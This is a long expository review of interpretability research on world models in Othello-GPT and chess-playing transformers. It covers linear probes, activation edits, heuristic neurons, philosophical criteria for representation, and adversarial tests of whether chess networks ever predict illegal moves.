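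One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a move to A4 often traps discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, which leaves all three belonging to the player who has just moved. A neuron in the first layer suppresses the A4 neuron if nobody has played on B4. Neither neuron checks the whole line. The students found that the A4 rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so the same arrangement one row down needs different neurons.

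Two positions show when rules like this work. In both, Black has just played A4, so the network should label black discs "yours" and white discs "mine". In the first position, the move traps white discs on B4 and C4 against a black disc on D4, so both white discs flip to black. In the second, B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all white and F4 is empty, so nothing in row 4 flips. The move is legal only because it遮traps a white disc on B5 diagonally against a black disc on C6. The table adds up some votes on C4, using invented numbers. A positive total means "mine" and a negative total means "yours".

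| Rule | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| C4 was white before the move | +1 | +1 |
| A4 was just played; B4 and C4 are occupied | −2 | −2 |
| Total from these two rules | −1, "yours" (correct) | −1, "yours" (wrong) |
| No black disc ends the line from A4 | 0 | +2 |
| Total from all three rules | −1, "yours" (correct) | +1, "mine" (correct) |

The real A4 neuron does fire in some positions where the discs have not been flipped. In those positions, the network usually still computes the right contents for B4 and C4, but in a later layer than it otherwise would. More generally, the probe's reading of a square often changes back and forth over the first five layers, as one would expect if rules that are usually right kept correcting one another.

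The students found a similar arrangement for legal moves. They counted 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty C1 with an opponent's disc on D2 and the player's own on E3. In 60,000 positions, 610 neurons each detected a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered about three quarters of the patterns. Switching one off lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average, which suggests that several neurons usually support the same move.

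Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. This count helps predict legal moves because corner and edge squares are rarely legal early in a game and often legal later, but that pattern is a statistical regularity rather than a rule of the game.

If the network works this way, it should make mistakes in rare arrangements where it learned no correcting rule. A short program that applied the game's rules would make none. The students suggested this could explain the network's few illegal predictions, though they had not yet examined those errors. Garg found that errors are more common after a pass, and Cao and colleagues measured a rise in illegal-move probability over the course of a game. Both findings fit the prediction, but neither is decisive, because a network that applied one general rule imprecisely could also do worse after passes and in long games.

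### Describing neurons with decision trees

The students had picked out neurons by looking for particular patterns. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no tests. The test results that lead to a high activation can be written as a rule, for example that C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine".

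For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, such a tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The network's predictions stayed accurate when Singh and colleagues replaced these neurons with their trees' predictions, but performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead. The short rules therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

The researchers also tested whether the rules were as specific as they looked. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one line and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. Outside the central 16 squares, this happened in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal and 0.76% of positions where the other line did. The network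 thus seems to use partly separate neurons for different lines into the same square.

The same results also show that the rules are incomplete. With the relevant neurons off, the move still kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than 92% of cases, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms contribute. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer didn't fit a short tree. Some may follow rules with more than four conditions, which a long line of discs would require, and others may make sense only as a group.

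Their trees also take the board as input, so the rules they found in the later layers are about a board. Singh and colleagues found that trees did about as well when given the board that probes read from the network as when given the true board. They then tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board by removing the probe's directions from the activations and training a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so the local rules apparently use a single representation of the board at that point in the network.

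### The same pattern in arithmetic

Othello-GPT is a small network trained on one game, but researchers have found similar mechanisms in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four such models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". To find which components matter, they replaced one component's activations at a time with its activations on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components they identified in Llama3-8B accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts.

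About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to get the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple heuristics. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of numbers ending in 8, and a third does so for numbers from 155 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, gets support from all three. If the third neuron instead supported numbers from 165 to 175, the model would answer 168. A child who subtracts column by column would be unlikely to make that mistake in the same way.

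Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models neither memorise sums nor follow a general algorithm. The finding covers short sums that the models answered correctly without written working, so it doesn't show how a model works through a calculation in steps. Still, the finding makes it harder to dismiss the Othello heuristics as a quirk of one small network.

### Whether heuristics rule out a world model

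A common reply is that the two sides are describing different things, since one group found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT and the other found the rules that compute and read it. They can both be right under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, by which a network uses a world model if its computation can be split into a function *g* from the input to an internal state and a function *h* from that state to the output. Because *g* doesn't have to be simple, a thousand local rules that together produce the right board would qualify.

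The design of a transformer gives another reason to expect local rules. Othello-GPT can't follow a game as a person can, by updating the board after each move, because it finishes computing the board in a late layer, and the early layers at the next move can't access that result. It has eight layers to deal with up to 60 moves, so it must do much of the work in parallel. An exact method that runs in parallel can look like a set of unrelated checks. For example, a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a few steps consists of simple operations on individual digits, and no single part of it looks like addition. The local rules found in individual neurons could therefore still add up to a systematic method.

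Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that affects its moves, but she still thinks the distinction between a bag of heuristics and a world model matters. She compares the heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, the system of circles once used to predict the positions of the planets, and a world model to an orrery, a mechanical model whose parts move as the planets do. Both can give accurate answers, but she considers the heuristics neither efficient nor abstract, and she doubts that they could adapt to a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so a fair test would compare how quickly it and a new network learn the larger game.

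Her objection suggests that a systematic model, unlike a bag of heuristics, should be compact, apply the same rule everywhere on the board, and be right about boards that almost never occur.

The network seems to store the board more compactly than it computes it. Lee and colleagues could rebuild the separate directions for every square and its content from one shared set of vectors, so the stored board has considerable common structure. The rules that compute the board seem to have much less. The rule for A4 applies to only one place, and the network uses hundreds of neurons for line patterns that a programmer could generate by applying a single rule in eight directions across the board.

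The results on rare boards are also mixed. Othello-GPT finds legal moves even on edited boards that no legal game can reach. But because the edits put the unusual board in the network directly, they test only *h*, the step from board to moves, and not whether the network could have computed such a board correctly from a list of moves. The A4 neuron and the errors after passes suggest that local rules are more likely to fail in that first step, *g*.

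### When the same moves give different boards

Chawla and colleagues looked for shared machinery in another way, by training one network on both Othello and a variant they call NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. If Black plays A4 when there are white discs on B4, C4 and D4 and a black disc on E4, all three white discs flip in ordinary Othello, but C4 stays white in NoMidFlip. The two games use the same tokens, and many lists of moves are legal in both, so the same list can produce a different board in each game.

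The best a network can do with such a list *s* is to weigh the two games by how likely each is:

*P*(*x* | *s*) = Σ *P*(*g* | *s*) × (1 / number of legal moves in *g*)

The sum runs over the games *g* in which *x* is legal. If both games are equally likely and the first has ten legal moves and the second has eight, a move legal in both should get 0.5/10 + 0.5/8, or about 11%. A move legal only in the first should get 5%.

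The probe directions for the two games were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, although a network that had learned two separate sets of rules might have represented each game's board in an unrelated way. Edits made with one game's directions changed the predictions for the other game almost as well as edits made with that game's own directions. The directions differed most on the squares where the two games most often differ.

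Chawla and colleagues also located a small circuit in the network that handles the disagreement between the games. Neurons in the fourth layer mark the squares where the games conflict, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes that information on. On lists that fit both games, 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%. When the researchers disabled the circuit, the network still gave 96% of its probability to legal moves, but moves legal only in the wrong game became about a hundred times more likely.

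These results count against the idea that the network has a separate bag of rules for each game. They are weaker evidence on whether it has a general rule for flips. The two games have the same test for a legal move and flip discs identically on short lines, so a neuron as local as the one for A4 could work in both. The experiment also measured only sharing between games, not sharing between squares.

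A second variant, DelFlank, has a different starting position, lets players move next to any of their own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Few DelFlank games stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to fit both sets of rules at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. A longer list of moves that fits both almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, and the network treats it that way. On such lists, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%.

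The network loses little by ignoring a board it almost never needs. But a program with the DelFlank rules could work out that board from any legal list of moves, however rare. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the network towards DelFlank in its second layer, the accuracy of the DelFlank board rose only to 77%. The push may have been too crude to switch the network fully to DelFlank, or the network may never have learned to apply the DelFlank rules to lists so unlike its training games.

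## The case that having a world model is a matter of degree

A network can meet one part of a definition of "world model" and fail another. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network contained a readable representation of the board but apparently didn't use it. Othello-GPT uses its representation, yet late in a game it sometimes finds the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. Researchers who take the third position think that "does it have a world model?" combines several questions, and that people who disagree are often answering different ones.

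Some of this disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition. Chawla and colleagues think part of the disagreement would go away if researchers agreed to use the term for a representation of the current state, not a simulator. But two people who accept that definition can still disagree about the one-layer network, if one cares whether it represents the board and the other cares whether that representation affects its output.

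### What counts as a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg drew up their criteria after seeing heated arguments in which it wasn't clear what people were disagreeing about. They start with a world *w*, which could be a game in progress. The network receives only an observation of it, *o*(*w*), such as the list of moves, and its early layers *f*₁ turn this into activations. The network contains a world model if a probe *p* can turn the activations into a simplified description of the world, *m*(*w*):

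*p*(*f*₁(*o*(*w*))) = *m*(*w*)

For Othello-GPT, *m*(*w*) is the contents of the 64 squares. In the paper's own example, a robot vacuum cleaner films a living room, and *m*(*w*) is the robot's position on a floor plan. The plan leaves out nearly everything in the room but is enough for the robot to steer by.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. If *p* could be any function, a researcher could compute anything from the activations and call the result *m*(*w*). Both functions therefore have to be simple. The probe might have to be linear, for example, and the description has to be easy for a person to understand. Further criteria exclude other trivial cases.

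| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple probe can read the state from the raw input | A state that the input already contains in plain form |
| Emergent | No equally simple probe can read the state from the output | A network trained to report the state |
| Causal | The state predicts how some aspect of the output varies | A state that the network contains but ignores |
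| Causally complete | The state determines the whole output | A network that also relies on other information |

A representation found in a language model may not meet the "learned" criterion, because counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough linear picture of some facts about geography and society. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places from language models' activations, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the models learned this map.

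Their other example comes from the mathematics of changing systems. Suppose a network receives only the angle of a swinging pendulum, measured at regular intervals. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. By a theorem of Floris Takens, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a state of *n* numbers, so five successive angles would be enough for the pendulum. Finding both numbers in the network's activations would therefore be less impressive than it might seem, because the input already contained the state.

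In Othello, this criterion excludes information about which squares are occupied, because a linear probe can read that from the raw list of moves. The colours of the discs meet the criterion much more convincingly, as Garg's comparison with summaries of the moves showed.

To illustrate the "causal" criterion, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron controls the tone of the output but doesn't determine the next character, so this model of the reviewer's mood is causal without being causally complete. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think a causally complete model may be possible in small artificial tasks, but they doubt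 that anyone will ever find one in ChatGPT.

A world model can also be local, working only for some inputs. They speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Since networks rarely compute anything perfectly, the equation usually holds only approximately. A network that roughly satisfies it may have "a world model that only partially explains the system's behavior", with heuristics accounting for the rest. They think many networks may work this way and cite Othello-GPT as an example.

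### A map in a drawer and a map in use

Philosophers of mind face a similar problem with brains. A great many things in an animal's head resemble or correlate with things outside it, and a theory of representation has to explain which of them represent anything. One family of theories takes maps as its model. Pair each internal item *a* with something in the world, *f*(*a*). The internal items mirror the world if some relation *R* among them matches a relation *S* among the things they are paired with:

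*R*(*a*, *b*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds

On a town map, *R* could be "within a centimetre of" and *S* could be "within a hundred metres of".

Mirroring of this kind is easy to produce. If you drop 64 coins on the floor, pair each one with a square of an Othello board, and call two coins "linked" if their squares touch, the coins mirror the layout of the board perfectly, but they don't represent it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that mirroring can help to make something a representation only if the system uses it. Relations among internal items must mirror relations in the world, and the system must use that mirroring. As Artiga (2026) describes this family of views, using such a correspondence also separates these mechanisms from detectors. A doorbell, for example, responds to a visitor but has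 no internal layout that matches anything.

A paper map in a drawer meets the first condition because the distances between the station, bridge and market on the map are proportional to the distances in the town. It fails the second because nobody is using those distances. It meets both once a visitor uses it to choose the shorter of two routes to the market. People would still call the paper in the drawer a map, since somebody drew it to be read. Nobody drew the patterns in a network, so whether they count as a map depends much more on whether the network uses them.

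Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides exploitation into two parts. One is causal sensitivity, meaning that the internal relations affect what the system does. If the printer had put the bridge further south on the map, the visitor would have taken a different route. By contrast, any slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.

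The other part is success relevance, which means the system does better at its task when the match is closer. A visitor with an accurate map arrives sooner than one with a distorted one. Williams imagines a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to those patterns, the match with the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

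The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT meets both parts for the contents of its squares, since its success depends on the internal board matching the real one. The evidence is weaker for the geometry that Lee and colleagues found, in which neighbouring squares tend to have similar vectors. Their edits changed what stood on a square but not the relations between the squares' vectors, like changing a label on the visitor's map without moving any of the places. The edits therefore don't test whether the network exploits the layout.

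### Applying the conditions to language models

Williams considers whether a model trained only on text can represent real places, and discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models name capitals. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland, certain layers had added a vector to its activations. The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, which turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that the model is causally sensitive to the relation between its internal items for a country and for that country's capital.

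The relation could still mirror either political facts or patterns in text. Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but the words "Warsaw" and "Poland" also often appear together. The model might use only the pattern in the text, and match the political facts because people usually write about real capitals. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, separately adjusting them to fit the word statistics, and comparing how much each change improves performance. The two adjustments should sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

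The comparison needs a standard of success, which Williams takes from how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital, but still the most probable next word. Giving that answer would count as a success for a model trained only to predict text. Williams argues that it would count as a failure for a model also trained on human ratings of qualities such as honesty, because that training favours true answers. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and few of them would know about the move.

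In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's true coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the country. They didn't test the rival explanation that word statistics account for this, and Williams considers it a serious but unsettled possibility that text-only models represent the real world. This problem is much smaller for Othello-GPT because the probable next tokens in random games are the legal moves, so predicting the text is the same as getting the facts right.

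Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say that a pattern of activations represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. They use a pond to show that something can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

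The third criterion affects how to interpret mistakes. If a chess model's internal board has a bishop on the wrong square, the model has misrepresented the position, and misrepresenting a position requires representing it.

Millière and Buckner count the Othello results as tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models, at least in toy domains. They think a language model could acquire a model of the real world only if its training text contained enough information and the pressure to predict that text well was too strong for shortcuts to suffice. In 2024 they saw limited evidence that most existing models met these conditions. They also knew of no suitable interventions on the most capable models, such as GPT-4, partly because companies had not released the weights.

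### Four questions in place of one

These criteria can be turned into four questions that experiments can answer separately.

| Question | For a visitor with a town map | For a network trained on a board game |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state be read? | An onlooker can find the market on the map | A simple probe recovers the board from the activations but not from the raw list of moves |
| Is it used? | Redrawing the bridge changes the visitor's route | Editing a square changes the predicted moves to match |
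| Is it consistent across histories? | Visitors who reach the market by different streets point to the same spot | Different lists of moves that lead to the same position allow the same continuations |
| Does it carry over to new tasks? | The map also helps someone plan a delivery round | After a little training on a new task that depends on the board, the network uses the board to solve it |

The chess records e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 and g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5 lead to the same position. A network that tracks the position should treat the same moves as legal after both. If it trained on human games, it needn't give those moves the same probabilities, because people who open with the knight may tend to play differently later.

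A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to another. For the one-layer Othello network, the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is apparently no. For a table listing the legal moves after every possible sequence in tic-tac-toe, the answer to the third would be yes, even though the table contains no representation of the board. The Othello experiments with probes and edits mainly address the first two questions, so they leave much unsettled even about Othello-GPT. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) go further and propose studying "world modeling" as an activity that involves several capacities, instead of asking whether a network has a world model.

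### Whether to keep a yes-or-no standard

One objection is that if every network gets a partial score, it is hard to see what result would show that a network lacks a world model. Its defenders can treat each new failure as a slightly lower score. Researchers apply very different standards. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider it reasonable that one study inferred a world model in a language model from results well above chance but far from perfect. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs a firmer answer. Soundness, which means never predicting an illegal move after any valid sequence, at least has the advantage that a single counterexample refutes it.

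The reply is that soundness is a standard for behaviour and doesn't settle what is inside the network. The tic-tac-toe table is perfectly sound, while a network with an accurate board could be unsound because it sometimes misapplies the rules. An engineer would need to fix that differently from an error in the board itself, and asking separate questions helps to tell which fault is present.

They can also have yes-or-no answers if researchers choose a pass mark before running the experiment. For instance, a researcher might require that a linear probe read 99% of squares correctly and that edits leave fewer than 0.2 errors on average. Othello-GPT would pass, and many other networks could fail. The right pass mark depends on the purpose. Reading 99% of squares correctly is strong evidence that a network computes flips, but it leaves about two wrong squares in every three boards, too many for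 someone who had to continue the game from that record.

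## Does a chess model use the board that can be read from it?

The edits to Othello-GPT's board worked on a network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that the same techniques had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on games between people. He suspected that it had trained on too few games. He could test this with chess, because billions of human games are available online. A chess position is also harder to track than an Othello position, because the six kinds of piece move differently.

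### Reading and editing a chess network's board

Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. The networks read each game one character at a time in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess engine, with draws counting as half a win. That setting plays at a rating of roughly 1300, well below most of the players in the training games. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating memorized games.

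Linear probes with "mine" and "yours" labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly from the larger network's activations, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network of the same size. Accuracy peaked at the twelfth of the 16 layers.

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. If the network was about to move a pawn from c2 to c3, for example, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, left the written record unchanged, and sampled five new moves. Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the sampled moves were legal on the board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were legal on that board, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece.

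After the edit, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on the edited board, but only 85.4% were legal on the original. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only on the edited board, such as a queen moving to the square the pawn has left. The network treated that square as empty in at least some cases, as one would expect if it works out moves from the board. Suppressing moves from c2, which wouldn't require a board, could produce only some of the edit's effect.

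The edits were less precise than those in Othello. Deleting the pawn on c2 also made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct, and 8% of the moves were still illegal on the edited board. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each move separately, about 98% were legal, so much of the remaining error may come from using the wrong strength.

Human games, unlike random ones, have players of different strengths, so a network can predict them better if it estimates how strong the players are. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector". In a separate series of games against Stockfish, the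 larger network scored 69.6% without an edit, 72.3% with the skill vector added and 11.9% with it subtracted.

Karvonen then started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, and the network's score fell to 16.7%. Adding the skill vector raised the score to 43.2%, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as being between weak players. Karvonen suggests that the network was predicting the moves of weak players, which is reasonable after an opening that no strong player would produce. This probably explains only part of the drop, because the network scored 72.3% with the same edit from the normal starting position. A less accurate internal representation of the board might account for some of the rest.

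*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) repeated the deletion test on a 12-layer network trained on Lichess games. On average, the network gave moves legal on the edited board a total probability of 88.8% with the edit and 41.0% without it. As a control, the researchers added a random vector of the same length as the edit. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vector, but only 0.05% of the time with the probe's edit, so the direction of the edit matters and not just its size.

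They also changed several squares at once. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. The researchers built an edit that moved Black's pawn from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5:

*u* = *w*(d7) + *w*(e5) − *w*(d5) − *w*(e7)

Here *w*(d7) is the probe's direction for a black pawn on d7, and so on. White's pawn on e4 has no legal move on the edited board. The network now gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

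The results depend heavily on the method of editing. Davis and colleagues also built edits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. With these edits, the total was barely above the 41% they got with no edit. If they had tried only this method, they might have concluded that the network doesn't use its board.

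### An opponent that plays for illegal moves

These edits show that chess networks respond to their internal boards in ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity asked whether chess networks follow the rules in every game, and their results made them doubt that the networks use these boards at all.

They tested for soundness. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of legal moves after a valid list of moves *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the move the network predicts. The network is sound if

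*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every valid *s* after which a legal move exists.

A sound network may ignore some legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity require only soundness, which is at least possible in theory, because a 1967 theorem shows that learning to capture every legal continuation from examples alone is impossible in general.

They trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets were random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others were 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million Lichess games from the collection Karvonen used.

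| Training objective | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Next token | The move that came next in the game |
| All legal moves | Equal probability for every legal continuation |
| Next token, with a probe | The next move, while a linear probe on the last layer learns the board |
| All legal moves, with a probe | Every legal continuation, while the same kind of probe learns the board |

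In the last two rows, the probe and the network are trained together, so training can change the network's activations to make the board easier to read.

On new games like those in their training data, the networks trained on the three largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. To look for the exceptions, Balogh and Jelasity had each network play Black against opponents that play only legal moves, chosen to lead the network to make an illegal one. The most effective opponent was the Illegal Move Oracle. For each legal move White could make, it runs the network on the resulting game and finds the highest probability the network gives to any illegal reply. It then plays the move for which that probability is greatest.

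Suppose White can push a pawn, castle or give check with a bishop, and the network would give its most probable illegal reply a probability of 1%, 3% or 40%, respectively. The 40% is the highest, so the oracle gives check. If the network's top prediction leaves Black's king in check, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the game continues and the oracle tries again on its next move.

A second opponent, the Board State Oracle, plays the legal move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network uses the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, errors in that board should lead to illegal moves.

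Balogh and Jelasity ran 1,000 games with each opponent. None of the 24 networks was sound, and most failed in nearly every game against their most effective opponent. The next-token network trained on 10 million random games failed in 97.2% of games against the Illegal Move Oracle, although 99.86% of its predictions were legal on ordinary test games. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of whole games, in which the opponent looked on every turn for a move that would make the network fail, while the second is a share of single predictions in typical positions.

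The success rates also count games in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. For that network, these wrong predictions made up slightly more of the oracle's successes than illegal moves did. Balogh and Jelasity found few such cases, and illegal moves made up the great majority of successes for nearly all other pairs of network and opponent.

### Unfamiliar openings and long games

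The next-token network trained on Lichess games failed much less often, about 39% of the time against the Illegal Move Oracle. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it seemed sound because its moves kept leading games to familiar positions. Human players mostly make sensible moves, so this network concentrates its probability on a few of them. The researchers therefore replaced the normal openings with random legal moves.

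| Opponent | Normal opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random legal moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Board State Oracle | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The network is clearly less reliable in strange positions, but game length may be part of the cause. The normal openings were only 10 moves long, so the later columns combine unusual positions with longer games. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking chess positions, has a similar limitation, since its random games differ from human ones in both length and choice of moves. Comparing random and human openings of equal length would help separate the two effects.

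Long games caused a more abrupt failure. No training game had more than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and many networks became extremely unreliable past that point. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board, since a position is the same whether it arises on move 100 or move 160.

But their networks follow the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game get no useful training, so a network that computed the board perfectly could still break down when it uses them. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes places in a way that extends more naturally to longer sequences. Some of these could predict legal moves beyond move 150, especially those trained on all legal moves. But they still showed a strong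 bias towards the training length and were less sound overall.

The length limit also makes it harder to compare training objectives. Against random moves, the Lichess network trained on all legal moves failed in 91.4% of games, compared with 10.7% for the next-token network. But the all-legal-moves network also played longer games, averaging 132 moves after the opening rather than 50. This is probably because the next-token network imitates human players and so beats a random opponent quickly, while the other treats all legal moves alike and plays on until it fails at the length limit.

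### The argument that the board is not used

The Board State Oracle was surprisingly worse than random moves at making the Lichess network play illegal moves, with both normal and random openings. Balogh and Jelasity checked that it did make the probe's readings less accurate, but the network usually kept making legal moves. They infer that the board the probe reads has little effect on the network's predictions.

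They also compared gradients at the last layer. Let *x* be the activations there. The gradient of an error is the direction in which a small change to *x* would increase that error fastest. One gradient, *g*_B, belongs to the probe's error about the board, and the other, *g*_NT, to the network's error about the next token. If both depended on the same information, a change that damaged the board should often damage the prediction too, and the directions should overlap. The measure is

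1 − cos(*g*_B, *g*_NT),

which is 0 when the directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so the two directions were almost unrelated.

Training a network together with a probe didn't help much either. For the next-token Lichess network, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the Illegal Move Oracle succeeded in 65.9% of games after 20 random moves, compared with 66.7% without joint training.

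Balogh and Jelasity call the benefit of the extra training negligible, but it was larger in the strangest positions. After 60 random moves, the oracle's success rate was 79.7% with the extra training and 86.4% without it, and random moves caused failures in 34.3% of games with it and 49.5% without it. There was only one network of each kind, so the difference might be due to chance in training, but it is too large to ignore in an argument that depends on there being no benefit.

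Balogh and Jelasity's last piece of evidence concerns the illegal moves that the Board State Oracle provoked. They checked these moves against the board that the probe read, and they report a ratio of 0.193 for the next-token Lichess network. According to the table's caption, this is the share of the illegal moves that would have been legal on the probe's board, but according to the main text, it is the share that were also illegal there.

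The two descriptions have opposite implications. If the caption is right, about 81% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, so the network usually made moves that the board in its activations ruled out. If the text is right, about 81% were legal on the probe's board, so the network was usually playing correctly on a mistaken board, which would be evidence that it uses the board. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probe is closer to the truth than the network's predictions are. That fits only the caption, so the caption is probably correct.

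### What a probe on the last layer can show

All of this evidence comes from the last layer. The only remaining step is to convert that layer's output into probabilities, and later tokens can't use the output either. The network must have computed its answer by that point, and no later step requires the board position.

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, for instance, the middle layers might represent White's knight on f3 and use it to work out that Black's pawn on e5 is under attack. The last layer only has to favour a good reply, such as moving the knight from b8 to c6. A probe could read any remaining trace of the knight on f3 there, but changing that trace would not affect the move. The gradients would then be at right angles even though the network had used the board a few layers earlier. The published figures are also averages, so cases where the two directions partly agreed could cancel out cases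 where they partly opposed each other.

The extra training has the same problem. The probe is trained together with the network and reads the last layer, so the network can lower the probe's loss by putting a clean copy of the board there, without the middle layers computing a better board or using it differently.

Karvonen's results show how much the choice of layer matters. He repeated the deletion test on his 8-layer network, editing one layer at a time. With no edit, 41.0% of the network's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed.

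| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7% |
| Second | 23.0% |
| Third | 47.6% |
| Fourth | 73.4% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Sixth | 77.2% |
| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer alone worked nearly as well as editing several layers, which gave 90.4%, while editing the last layer had almost no effect. Someone who tested only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use its board.

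Davis and colleagues' network is a closer match to Balogh and Jelasity's, with the same number of layers, vector size and notation for moves. In the January 2026 preprint of their article, Davis and colleagues report that edits worked best between the third and seventh layers and became less effective after that. But a probe could still read 94% of squares correctly from the last layer, close to its peak of 95%. They suggest that late edits fail because the state "has already been used in downstream computations". The journal version omits this comparison of layers. Hazineh and colleagues had found the same pattern in Othello, where edits to the last two of eight layers had no effect.

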